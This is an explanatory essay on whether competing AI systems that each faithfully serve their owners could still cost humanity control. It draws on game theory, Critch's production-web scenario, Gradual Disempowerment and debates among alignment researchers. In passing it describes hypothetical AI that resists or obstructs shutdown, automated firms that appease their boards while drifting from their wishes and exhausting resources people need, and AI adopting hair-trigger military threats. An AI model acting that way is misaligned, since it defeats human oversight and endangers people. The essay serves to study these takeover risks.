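# Collective-Action Failures Among Faithful Agents as a Precedent for AI Disempowerment

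## Faithful agents, shared losses and the claim about AI

A collective-action failure occurs when participants each make a sensible choice alone but end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached together. Standard examples are fleets that fish a sea empty and states that arm against each other until all are poorer and none is safer. Some AI risk researchers treat such cases as a precedent. Companies and governments are handing more and more decisions to AI systems, and these researchers argue that the systems could together leave humanity without control of its own future, even if each serves its owner loyally. Critics answer that loyal systems would foresee this and help their owners avoid it, or that the earlier cases involved a great deal of waste but no loss of human control.

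### Principals and faithful agents

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever takes it on the agent. A chief executive is the agent of the shareholders, and an AI system is the agent of the company that runs it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out that delegation is useful only if the agent has some freedom to use its own judgment, and that the same freedom causes trouble when its goals differ from the principal's. Most economic research on delegation studies how to design contracts that discourage shirking when the agent has different goals and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. With AI, the problem starts earlier, because the builders have to give the agent its goals.

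A faithful agent does what its principal wants, as far as it can, and hides nothing from the principal. AI researchers usually use the term single-single alignment for one AI system reliably doing what one principal wants. Korinek and Balwit use "direct alignment" for nearly the same thing and contrast it with "social alignment", which considers everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does what he asked but harms other people by sharply increasing political polarisation, and he carries on regardless.

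A collective-action failure is stranger than that, because the principals themselves pay. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the sea view has a control problem: it is not doing what its principal wants. Two cars that each take the road their own passenger prefers, and jam it, have a cooperation problem, and both may be perfectly obedient. (A third route to bad collective results, which the AI developer Anthropic has warned about, is that harmless quirks in single agents compound when very many of them interact. That can happen without any conflict of interest, so it is a separate worry.)

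### The check-in game

In a setting simplified from a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), two rival companies each have an AI manager that runs daily business. Each board can either require its manager to check in with humans before any large decision or drop that requirement. The checks slow a company down. The table gives the value of each result to the two boards, with company A's number first.

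| | B keeps the checks | B drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

One way to get these numbers is to suppose that two companies compete for 4 units of business. If they move at the same speed, they get 2 each, and if one is faster, it takes all 4. Human checks are worth 1 to a board because they catch mistakes and keep the board informed. Two companies with checks therefore get 2 + 1 = 3 each, and two without get 2 each. If only one company drops its checks, it becomes faster and gets 4, while its rival gets only the 1 from its checks.

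Each board now hands the choice to a perfectly faithful manager. If the rival keeps its checks, dropping them yields 4 for the board and keeping them yields 3. If the rival drops its checks, dropping yields 2 and keeping yields 1. Dropping is worth 1 more in either case, so a manager that does what its board wants drops the checks, whatever it expects the rival to do. The other manager does the same, and each board ends up with 2 when it could have had 3 if both had kept their checks.

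The manager's honesty does not prevent this outcome. The manager can explain all of this to the board in a memo, including the prediction that both companies will finish at 2. The board can agree and still tell the manager to go ahead, because it cannot secure 3 by acting alone. If it keeps its checks while the rival drops them, it gets 1. Each company that drops its checks gains 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 2, but an agent's loyalty to its own board does not require it to count the other company's loss.

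Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The dilemma arises whenever each player ranks defecting alone first (here 4), then joint cooperation (3), joint defection (2) and cooperating alone (1). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, and the players need not be selfish. A group whose members rationally pursue any goals, even generous ones, can achieve less of what they want than if they had acted less rationally.

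*Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit, 1979) raises the same problem for ordinary morality, which tells people to put their own children, patients or clients first. Parfit's later work, as quoted by Adams (1989), calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had. The rule "serve your own board" fits that definition in the check-in game, because two managers who follow it leave their boards with 2, while two who disobeyed it and kept the checks because they happened to like procedure would leave them with 3.

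Sourbut and colleagues measure the principals' loss as a share of the range between everyone's best and everyone's worst result. In the check-in game the boards lose 1 out of a range of 3, or a third. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that the share can come arbitrarily close to 100% in a game with two players and two actions, even when each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays without error. For example, suppose joint checks are worth 100 to each board, dropping alone 101, joint dropping 1 and keeping alone 0. Dropping is still each agent's better choice whatever the other does, and the loss is now 99 out of 101. With more actions to choose from, the loss can stay close to total even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise states that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may still produce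 "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". In the theorems, disaster means a very low score for the principals, which does not show whether they are still in charge afterwards.

The result depends on the payoffs in the table, which people can change. If a regulator fined every company more than 1 unit for dropping its checks, keeping them would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The same would be true for a board that valued human checks at more than the 2 units of business it loses by keeping them. This loss is an alignment tax, the usual term for the speed, money or power an actor gives up to keep its AI faithful and under human direction. The two boards could also sign a binding agreement, and repeated play or agents that can read each other's code may offer other ways out. Faithful managers might be very good at arranging such solutions. Sourbut and colleagues show that if agents are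 perfectly aligned with their principals, individually capable and fully able to cooperate, no principal can do better without another doing worse. They remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperation would not have been in one to begin with. The game therefore shows only that fidelity by itself does not remove the dilemma, and the argument about AI is largely about what else faithful agents would bring with them.

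### The claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) made the argument at the scale of whole societies. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, pay the taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the steering, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. They point to rentier states as an example of what happens when the need weakens. These states live on oil or similar income, so they have less need to listen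 to their citizens.

AI that can replace human work and judgment would remove the need for people. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that do not, as in the check-in game, and governments would feel the same pressure from rival governments. Changes in one system then affect the others. For example, companies that profit from automation have more money to lobby for it. Remedies can also backfire. Supporting people with taxes on AI profits would make them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

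The drift does not require an AI that schemes. According to the paper, it can happen even if every AI system meets the "local specification of its goals", so methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". But following a local specification may not amount to fidelity, because an agent that carries out its instructions while it watches its principal lose everything is hardly doing what the principal wants.

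They use "disempowerment" to mean that humans become unable to command resources or meaningfully influence outcomes. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer while their influence over the economy and the state shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute version, people struggle to secure food, land and energy. They think the loss could be effectively irreversible and could end in human extinction.

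The argument's weak spot is that Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why human oversight would be a competitive handicap but don't estimate how large a handicap. In the check-in game, the outcome depends on whether the lost business outweighs the value of the checks. By their account, what they fear also has no complete historical precedent. Past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but all of them still depended on human beings, which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. An arms race or an emptied fishery can therefore support at most parts of the argument, and those parts need to be identified.

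### Five questions for a precedent

1. Were the agents faithful?
2. Did every principal lose?
3. Did the principals lose control, or only wealth?
4. Who gained?
5. Could anyone reverse the loss?

A case supports the whole claim about AI if the agents were faithful, every principal lost control, no other group of humans gained that control, and the loss was irreversible.

Fidelity is hard to judge after a bad outcome, because everyone involved looks disloyal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system was misaligned. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, exactly as its users wished. If transformers later did great damage, a test based on results would retrospectively classify that AI as misaligned. Courts avoid this problem in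 negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann similarly wants AI systems to be judged against a record of what the principal wanted, established beforehand. Otherwise, "faithful agents never ruin their principals" becomes true by definition, and no historical case could count against it.

Every principal lost if each ended up with less than it could have had through cooperation, even if each is better off than it was a year earlier. In the check-in game, both boards may be richer than before and still each have one point less than they would have had by cooperating. If one side did better than it would have under cooperation, that side won.

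Losing control is different from losing wealth. People in a state of relative disempowerment keep their money but lose their influence, whereas a family firm may run its own affairs until the day it goes bankrupt. If a few humans gain the control that the rest lose, the result is power concentration, which may be terrible but leaves humans in charge. All humans can lose control only if every party's share can shrink at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that this is possible because control is not always zero-sum and several parties can lose it simultaneously, although systems built largely on humans are less likely to fail all at once.

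A price war meets the tests of fidelity and shared loss but fails all the others. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each manager loyally cuts prices because the owner wants customers, and soon both owners earn less than if prices had stayed up. But the owners still own and run their stations, and the money they lose goes to drivers through lower prices. If the owners could agree to raise prices again, they would recover their profits the same day. The main obstacle is competition law, which forbids such agreements because the public benefits from lower prices.

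The payoff table for that price war can be identical to the one for the two boards. The table ranks the results for each player but doesn't show what the loss consists of, who else benefits or how long it lasts, so a case can match the dilemma exactly and still provide no evidence about control. Even the check-in game, where the boards do give up oversight, doesn't by itself produce permanent disempowerment, because both boards could restore the checks next quarter and each would be better off by 1. For the loss to become permanent, something else has to happen after the last move in the table. For example, the companies could forget how to operate with humans in the loop, or the managers could refuse to take the checks back, in which case they would no longer be faithful.

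## The case that faithful AI agents could still cost humans control

Anyone who fears that faithful AI could cause a worse loss than the boards suffered in the check-in game has to explain why competition would go further and why people could not reverse the result. A common starting point is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog essay about systems that people cannot leave even though everyone hates them.

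### The pattern in *Meditations on Moloch*

Alexander, a psychiatrist, borrows the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for whatever makes civilisation worse than the people in it would like. Alexander attributes this to competition. People compete for something such as profit, votes or territory, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that they all value. Those who make the trade drive out those who refuse. Once every survivor has made it, nobody has an advantage and the thing they gave up is gone, and the process repeats when somebody finds another trade.

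One of his examples is a factory owner in a highly competitive branch of the garment industry. The owner might like to pay the workers more, but higher wages mean higher prices, and cheaper rivals would take the customers. Many of the rivals may also want to pay more, but none of the owners can do so without a firm guarantee that nobody will undercut the others.

The factory owner competes on his own account, so the question of a faithful agent does not come up. It does in the example of the US Congress. By the figures Alexander gives, only 9% of Americans liked Congress, but 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person. Each member has reason to please the home district at the expense of the rest of the country. Voters are therefore fairly content with their own agent and disgusted with what the agents produce together. As a case of shared loss, this is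 a good human analogue of the claim about AI. Control is another matter, because the voters can still throw their representatives out. (Approval is also a weak test of fidelity, since people approve of agents who have misled them.)

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already stripped away everything people value. Some resources are still spare, there are physical limits on how badly people can be treated and still work, governments and social codes help people coordinate, and markets and elections partly reward giving people what they want. He imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia whose owner cannot let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying the coffee, and cannot cut wages too far or Ethiopians will stop working there. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the owner has no more reason to care what Ethiopian workers want.

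He expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Robots would outdo increasingly capable people until they had shut all humans out of the market, although he allows that a few robot owners might do well. A decade later, *Gradual Disempowerment* put the same dependence on human work at the centre of its argument. He hopes for a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to end competition. If several competing entities were likely to reach that level at once, he writes, "we would be super-doomed". He does not argue this separately for AIs that each serve an owner well, and it is not obvious that the claim applies to them.

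*slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook is much better if they are only 95% selfish. How much a little kindness helps depends on the payoffs. In the check-in game, a board that drops its checks gains 1 and its rival loses 2, so the board would keep them only if it cared about the rival more than half as much as about itself, which few shareholders would want.

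### The production web

Critch, a researcher who has also worked as an algorithmic stock trader, applied the pattern to AI companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* in March 2021. Its main story, the "production web", goes roughly as follows.

Software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and firms that make little use of it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Soon a group of them in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, can operate without outside input. They retire their human workers on generous terms.

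At first this looks good for everyone else, because goods become very cheap. But banks are too slow for the automated firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. The firms are also hard to take to court, because competition law judges harm by the effect on consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the boards can no longer tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure of the answer, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

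Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software takes over the engineers' jobs before the managers'. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and countries with loose rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or become insignificant. Each version describes what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which reaches the same outcome whichever participants carry out the steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant gets there even if one member wanders off for a while and different people take the lead. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough, and that changing the conditions under which they all compete might even be easier.

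However, a writer can make any number of versions of a story end the same way. These all assume that full automation wins quickly and that no large customer, union or government delays it for long. Real companies often stay inefficient for decades, and customers sometimes revolt.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, retells the story and adds precedents for its later stages. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People built the oil and tobacco industries and then found them very hard to regulate. Colonies that at first depended on a home country grew strong enough to revolt. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

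These cases bear on control more directly than low wages do, but each is an imperfect precedent. As Critch and Russell note, people reversed the damage after the flash crash. In the oil business and the colonial revolts, the winners were other humans. The ants did lose their independence, but they are weak evidence for what could happen to humans.

### The dropped check-ins

The firms in Critch's first version of the production web are not faithful agents. They pursue goals that formed while developers were training the early software to be good at business, and nobody can determine those goals from the finished system. AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy objected that such firms are simply misaligned with their owners. Critch replied with the sequence of events behind the check-in game.

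In that version, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive more and more often to act without meeting first. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

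Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and considers it unsafe to round a value very close to 1 up to 1. Suppose a chief executive makes the decision the board would have wanted 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the slips are independent, the chance of making 10,000 decisions without one is about 37%, and over a million decisions it is practically zero. A company can therefore drift from what its board wants even if its chief executive is loyal. Regular check-ins would catch many of the slips before they accumulate.

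But the calculation counts a single slip as failure, and companies often survive bad decisions. Drift is much more dangerous if the slips are all in the same direction. Critch expects them to be, because he thinks automated companies will find it easier to reach agreements on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

In 2021 he put the chance of such a race, in which two or more societies each gradually give up control over their technology, ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both figures are personal judgements, and he said they had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, as computer scientists began to discuss such dangers more openly and governments pressed for regulation.

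### Disasters that people saw coming

A faithful chief executive would presumably see all this coming and warn the board. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls such advice the biggest reason for hope. But he doubted it would be enough in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026, because people have seen bad outcomes approaching before and failed to prevent them.

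His main example is the world wars. He suggests that everyone could perhaps see the First World War coming and that the efforts to stop it contributed to it, though this reading of 1914 needs checking against the historical record. He also says that companies grow more bureaucratic over time, even though everyone in them can see it happening and knows it has happened many times before. His third example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Giving each producer a faithful AI would not solve this, because the producers would still be competing for the same audience.

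Clickbait fits the check-in game well, at least for the producers, but it is weak evidence about control because viewers can close the page and the platforms make money from those who don't. Bureaucracy is in tension with Critch's story, since Duvenaud's companies accumulate slow human procedures despite competition, while competition forces Critch's companies to scrap them. Both can happen, but if firms can survive for decades with so many meetings and sign-offs, the pressure to drop human checks may be weaker than the production web requires.

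Some other cases in the interview come closer to a loss of control. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. English kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role while Parliament and the press took over the real decisions. Duvenaud fears that people who own a machine economy they neither run nor understand would be in a similar position.

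He also cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia in the 1700s, where elites did not want an educated population but paid for schools because armies with muskets were beating older kinds of armies and needed educated soldiers. He reasons that if competition could force rulers to invest in their people, it could also force them to stop.

In each of these cases, a group with every formal advantage lost some of its power through a change that it could see and did not want, which the clickbait examples do not show. The cases support an important part of the argument, that ownership and rank are poor protection once others do the work. But they do not show humans as a whole losing power, because it went to merchants, members of parliament and, in the long run, ordinary citizens.

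Duvenaud thinks AI will strengthen the competitive pressures that already push civilisation towards results few people would choose. He also thinks faithful AI will help people see what is happening and coordinate. These effects work against each other, and he says "it's not at all clear which one is going to dominate". At present people have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. He expects their ability to coordinate to rise while their influence falls, so the danger is that they become good at reaching agreements only after they have too little influence to shape them.

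Duvenaud also worries that many people may never get a faithful adviser. A government has little reason to let its citizens use AI that would help them organise against it, and it might keep the fully loyal systems for itself. That seems a serious danger, but a different one, because citizens would be using AI that is not faithful to them and the government would gain what they lost. Duvenaud admits that his account ends without a "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent share of the machine economy's income. He says only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

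### A veto that costs too much to use

One argument from July 2025 is based on much more optimistic assumptions. It assumes that every AI system, however powerful, shuts down when its principal tells it to, never tries to prevent this, and does what its principal wants, at least to a fair extent. Every automated company would then have someone with a working off switch, but according to the argument, competition would still keep people from using it.

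A company that switches off its AI has to put slower humans in charge or wait while engineers change the system. Meanwhile, competitors that leave theirs running take its business. Owners may then learn never to use this veto, so it has no practical effect. Or some may use it and see their companies shrink until only companies whose owners don't use it matter. As in the check-in game, nobody wants to act alone. Each owner would like all the others to use their vetoes first, so that their own company can overtake the rest before they use theirs.

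The strength of this pressure depends on how often owners need the switch. A veto used once in ten years is much less of a burden than a human check before every large decision, so the argument holds only if competition is fierce or the AI needs frequent correction.

It also does not make the loss permanent, and the argument concedes as much. As long as the owners might one day agree to press their switches together, they can recover control, even after a very long time. Permanence requires that they go on failing to agree until something removes the option, and there are several candidates:

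- People might come to depend on automated organisations so heavily that switching them off would be a catastrophe in itself. Critch and Russell describe even the best ending of the production web as decades of economic dislocation and hardship, possibly with famine.
- Lawmakers might give AI systems a right not to be shut down.
- Owners might remove the switch themselves, out of affection for the AI or for fear that a hacker or a fellow board member would press it.
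- Systems that happen to get in the way of a shutdown while pursuing some other goal might survive more often than those that do not, until most systems are of that kind.

The last of these drops the assumption that every AI accepts shutdown. The others are compatible with it, but each requires years of bad decisions, during which a faithful adviser would have many chances to object.

An arrangement could in principle last even when nobody wants it. Alexander describes an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, including this one. If citizens expect their neighbours to enforce the rules, each of them obeys, and the system lasts even though they all hate it. Here all the people have lost control without any of them gaining it. Alexander himself calls the example contrived.

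### Which premises the precedents support

Put together from the words of the people who hold it, the argument runs like this:

1. Competition punishes anyone who holds on to a value that others are willing to give up. Alexander writes of the chance to make such a trade: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out."
2. Human oversight of AI is a value of this kind. Critch and Russell expect companies that insist on human workers to "quickly fall behind".
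3. Faithful agents do not change this, because each principal would sooner drop the oversight than lose to its rivals. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even with AI aligned to particular people or groups, civilisation might head towards "outcomes that no one wants".
4. Seeing the result in advance does not prevent it. People may all get good advice, Duvenaud says, and "it still can just be very hard to coordinate".
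5. Once the economy and the state no longer need people, nothing makes them serve people, and people cannot take control back. In Duvenaud's words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."
6. Humanity could therefore lose control of its future for good, even if every AI system faithfully serves its principal.

The precedents give the most support to the premise that restraint is a disadvantage in competition. Garment factories and clickbait are familiar examples, and nobody in the debate seriously denies that this happens. The precedents also give some support to the premise that foresight is not enough, but a list of failures cannot show how often people fail without a count of the disasters that people foresaw and agreed to avoid.

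These precedents give almost no indication of how much business a company would lose by keeping people in charge of its AI. The loss could be large or very small, and we can't estimate it from a sweatshop owner's margins. The claim that people could not take control back also needs a separate argument. Kings and aristocrats did not get their power back, but it had passed to other people, and people undid the flash crash soon after it happened.

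Congress offers some support for the remaining premise, about fidelity, since voters can be content with their own representatives and still dislike what Congress does as a whole. But members of Congress are not helping their constituents give up power permanently. Critics of the argument doubt that an agent that did this would count as faithful, even if it was following the orders of the people it serves and had given them fair warning.

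## The case that faithful agents would prevent it

In a 2021 comment on the production web, Kosoy wrote that it looked to her like an ordinary alignment failure. The management assistants and automated companies in Critch's story do not pursue the goals of the people who use or own them, so we can't infer from it how faithful agents would behave.

She granted two ways in which having many AI systems could be worse than having one. Systems loyal to different users could damage a resource they all share. Loyal systems might also have to compete with disloyal ones already on the market, and then any capability they gave up for safety would put them at a disadvantage. But she found neither in the story.

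Critch asked Kosoy whether she was inferring disloyalty from the bad ending or could point to a decision in which one system betrayed its own user. The question was fair because a bad outcome does not by itself show disloyalty. Kosoy's objection therefore stands only if a faithful system would have made some particular decision differently. Even then, disloyal rivals could still be a threat. Kosoy suspected that safety always reduces capability at least a little, so loyal systems would need a significant head start.

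### Christiano's dilemma

Christiano looked for that decision in the later part of the story, where the companies stop benefiting people. He asked Critch what an aligned chief executive decides at that point, and could think of two answers himself.

The chief executive may no longer be aligned, for example because a loyal one handed the job to a disloyal successor. In that case Kosoy is right. Or the chief executive may still want to benefit people but put nearly everything into staying competitive, knowing that rivals will overtake the company if it spends much on people's benefit now. Christiano asked what the trade-off is then, and why the company couldn't gather resources in much the same way as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them.

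Suppose two automated steel companies put all their profits into new mills for thirty years. One plans to pay everything out to its shareholders at the end, and the other plans to keep building mills for ever. Until then they make identical decisions and grow at the same rate, so competition cannot favour the company that never plans to pay its shareholders.

Real shareholders would want to eat during those thirty years, and whatever they take out slows the company down. Christiano thinks the amount is tiny. Critch agrees that supporting humans costs very little in the long run, but he expects ruthless companies to pull ahead quickly in the early years, because their creators will fail to agree on any restraint. (It also matters whether a careful company pays for its care once or for as long as it competes.)

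Christiano asked the same question about the story's ending, in which farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out while the machines still get their factories and electricity. If food and oxygen were desperately short, he argued, aligned AIs would work just as hard to secure those. This is convincing about food, which a company can grow or buy for its owners, but less convincing about air, because a company that stops polluting bears the whole cost and barely improves the air its owners breathe. A loyal chief executive could still build the owners a sealed shelter, but people without shares would have nobody to build one for them.

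Critch answered the dilemma with the example of the chief executive whose board tells it to skip the meetings. Christiano was not persuaded. He wrote that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Critch, who treats alignment as a matter of degree, preferred to call such a system "imperfectly aligned".

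The dilemma is strongest if a company loses little by staying answerable to its owners, and if the owners can still enforce their rights when they want to spend. Christiano mentioned a space race with insecure property rights, and war between blocs that save at different rates, as the most likely ways for competition to do harm. He thought the discussion should turn to the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange to avoid such wars.

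### Why not tell the board?

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't just explain to the board where things were heading. Even if most companies were behaving badly, a loyal one would want human help in avoiding a catastrophe. He allowed that the AIs, like the humans, might not see the danger, but he found it hard to see why they wouldn't.

Critch replied that by then the board has told the chief executive to move so fast that the two rarely talk. That explains why the board hears little about ordinary decisions, but not why a loyal chief executive would never mention that the company's present course ends with everyone dead.

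But a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The board in the check-in game drops its checks even after a candid memo, because it can't stop its rival. Somebody with power over both companies has to hear the warning too.

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same exchange that governments would listen if their AI advisers truthfully told them that unregulated competition would kill them along with everyone else. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and the major powers have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These powers would be few enough to strike a bargain, and they could accept a large cost and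 still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman thought their motives would be closer to those that have prevented nuclear war than to those behind climate policy, where most of the benefit goes to other people.

This works as long as a few actors hold most of the power. Shulman noted that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks despite good advice.

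The advisers must also be right. Another participant imagined governments that hand military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are very good at them. The systems adopt hair-trigger threats, tell their leaders about them and recommend them in good faith. Something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The reply was that leaders might trust a system because it does well in other fields, and that competition would tempt them to deploy it before testing it properly. This seems a serious gap in the argument, since nobody can check an adviser's judgement of a kind of war that has never happened.

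### Asking for advice and looking after oneself

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised the objection again in 2025, in comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the problem would not threaten humanity's existence if developers could make each AI loyal to its own principal without much extra cost, and he gave two main arguments for this view.

One argument is that people will ask their AIs how a proposed way of running a company or a country will affect them, and will choose something else if the answer is that it will leave all humans powerless. A critic replied that an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt said this missed the point. He doesn't object to letting a loyal AI make every decision, but he finds it incredible that very powerful people would never ask where this was leading.

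One of the paper's co-authors asked who would be seeking the AI's advice. An AI under government supervision might tell a citizen that the government needs drastic reform, then say that it can't help with that and offer mental health advice instead. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, could see why people would ask a loyal AI how to avoid bad outcomes, but he also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences does not make them wise. Byrnes pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen.

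The Chávez example is evidence only that a ruler can ignore advice about other people's welfare. The controls hurt Venezuelans, but Chávez remained president until he died in 2013. Such a ruler may still listen carefully to advice about keeping his own job, and Greenblatt's argument requires only that some powerful people do. Greenblatt concedes that advice may not be enough for problems that require coordination.

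Greenblatt's argument from self-interest is meant to cover that case. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power and will vote accordingly. He expects this to leave some humans in control even if nobody coordinates. In the check-in game, each board loses a third of what it could have had by choosing selfishly, but both boards still own their companies and collect their 2 units. A board that stops reviewing daily decisions keeps its right to dismiss the manager and decide where the profits go. Greenblatt thinks that handing over that right would be such a "crazily disempowering move" that people in power would almost never make it.

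Greenblatt also asked how corruption, coercion and failed cooperation would put anything other than humans in charge. These usually waste some power and move the rest from one group of people to another. For all humans to lose out, the waste would have to consume a substantial share of everything people own. He admitted that his argument isn't conclusive, because in principle everyone could grab what they can and do so much damage to everyone else that nobody keeps more than a tiny fraction.

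The argument also assumes that a right still works when its holder uses it. An owner who can't afford to switch off the company's AI has less control in practice than the articles of association grant. And it assumes that AI systems serve people rather than institutions. The co-author doubted this because he thought even prime ministers and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they nominally lead, and an AI loyal to a ministry or a corporation might do the same. Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI to something like a non-profit's mission statement, but he expects the people who control an organisation to insist that its AIs answer to them.

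### A few humans on top

If these arguments are right, some humans would stay in control, but most people could still lose any say in how the world is run. In a 2025 post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt called it "quite plausible" that power would end up with a smaller group of humans, but doubted that all humans would lose it.

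Tom Davidson, who also studies how people could use AI to carry out coups, developed this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In his opinion, the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He accepts that all humans could lose power even though developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe that misaligned AI causes. He calls his notes "very rough" and gives only the ratio. If the likelier outcomes had a 30% chance, it would leave about 3% for the version with faithful AI, which is still a lot for something irreversible. (Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but he didn't restrict that figure to worlds with faithful AI.)

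Davidson argues that when machines do all the work, people stop earning wages, but if AIs earn no wages either, all income goes to the machines' human owners. In the United States, where workers receive about 60% of national output, the owners' share would rise from roughly 40% to 100%. Humans as a group would lose no income, though people who live on a salary would lose almost all of theirs. If AIs did earn wages, Davidson expects competition from new copies to push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

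Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. He finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI labs would become powerless while truthful assistants were telling them exactly what was about to happen. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Because the change would be gradual, they would also have years to notice it and respond.

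Kulveit replied that wealth and formal authority are less secure than this. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people without wages would depend far more on its goodwill. The offices that became His Majesty's Revenue and Customs have collected duties since around the thirteenth century. Early kings had considerable control over the money and could spend it, but today the king has neither power. Kulveit also thinks that whoever produces a culture shapes what its consumers want. He argued that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AIs that produce the culture, and that the officials in charge of a government's AIs would presumably notice if the AIs began to serve the state at the officials' expense.

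The kings are a doubtful precedent for a quiet loss of power. As another reader of Davidson's post objected, Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power politely, but they knew what had happened to those three. On that reading, the closest AI parallel would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest.

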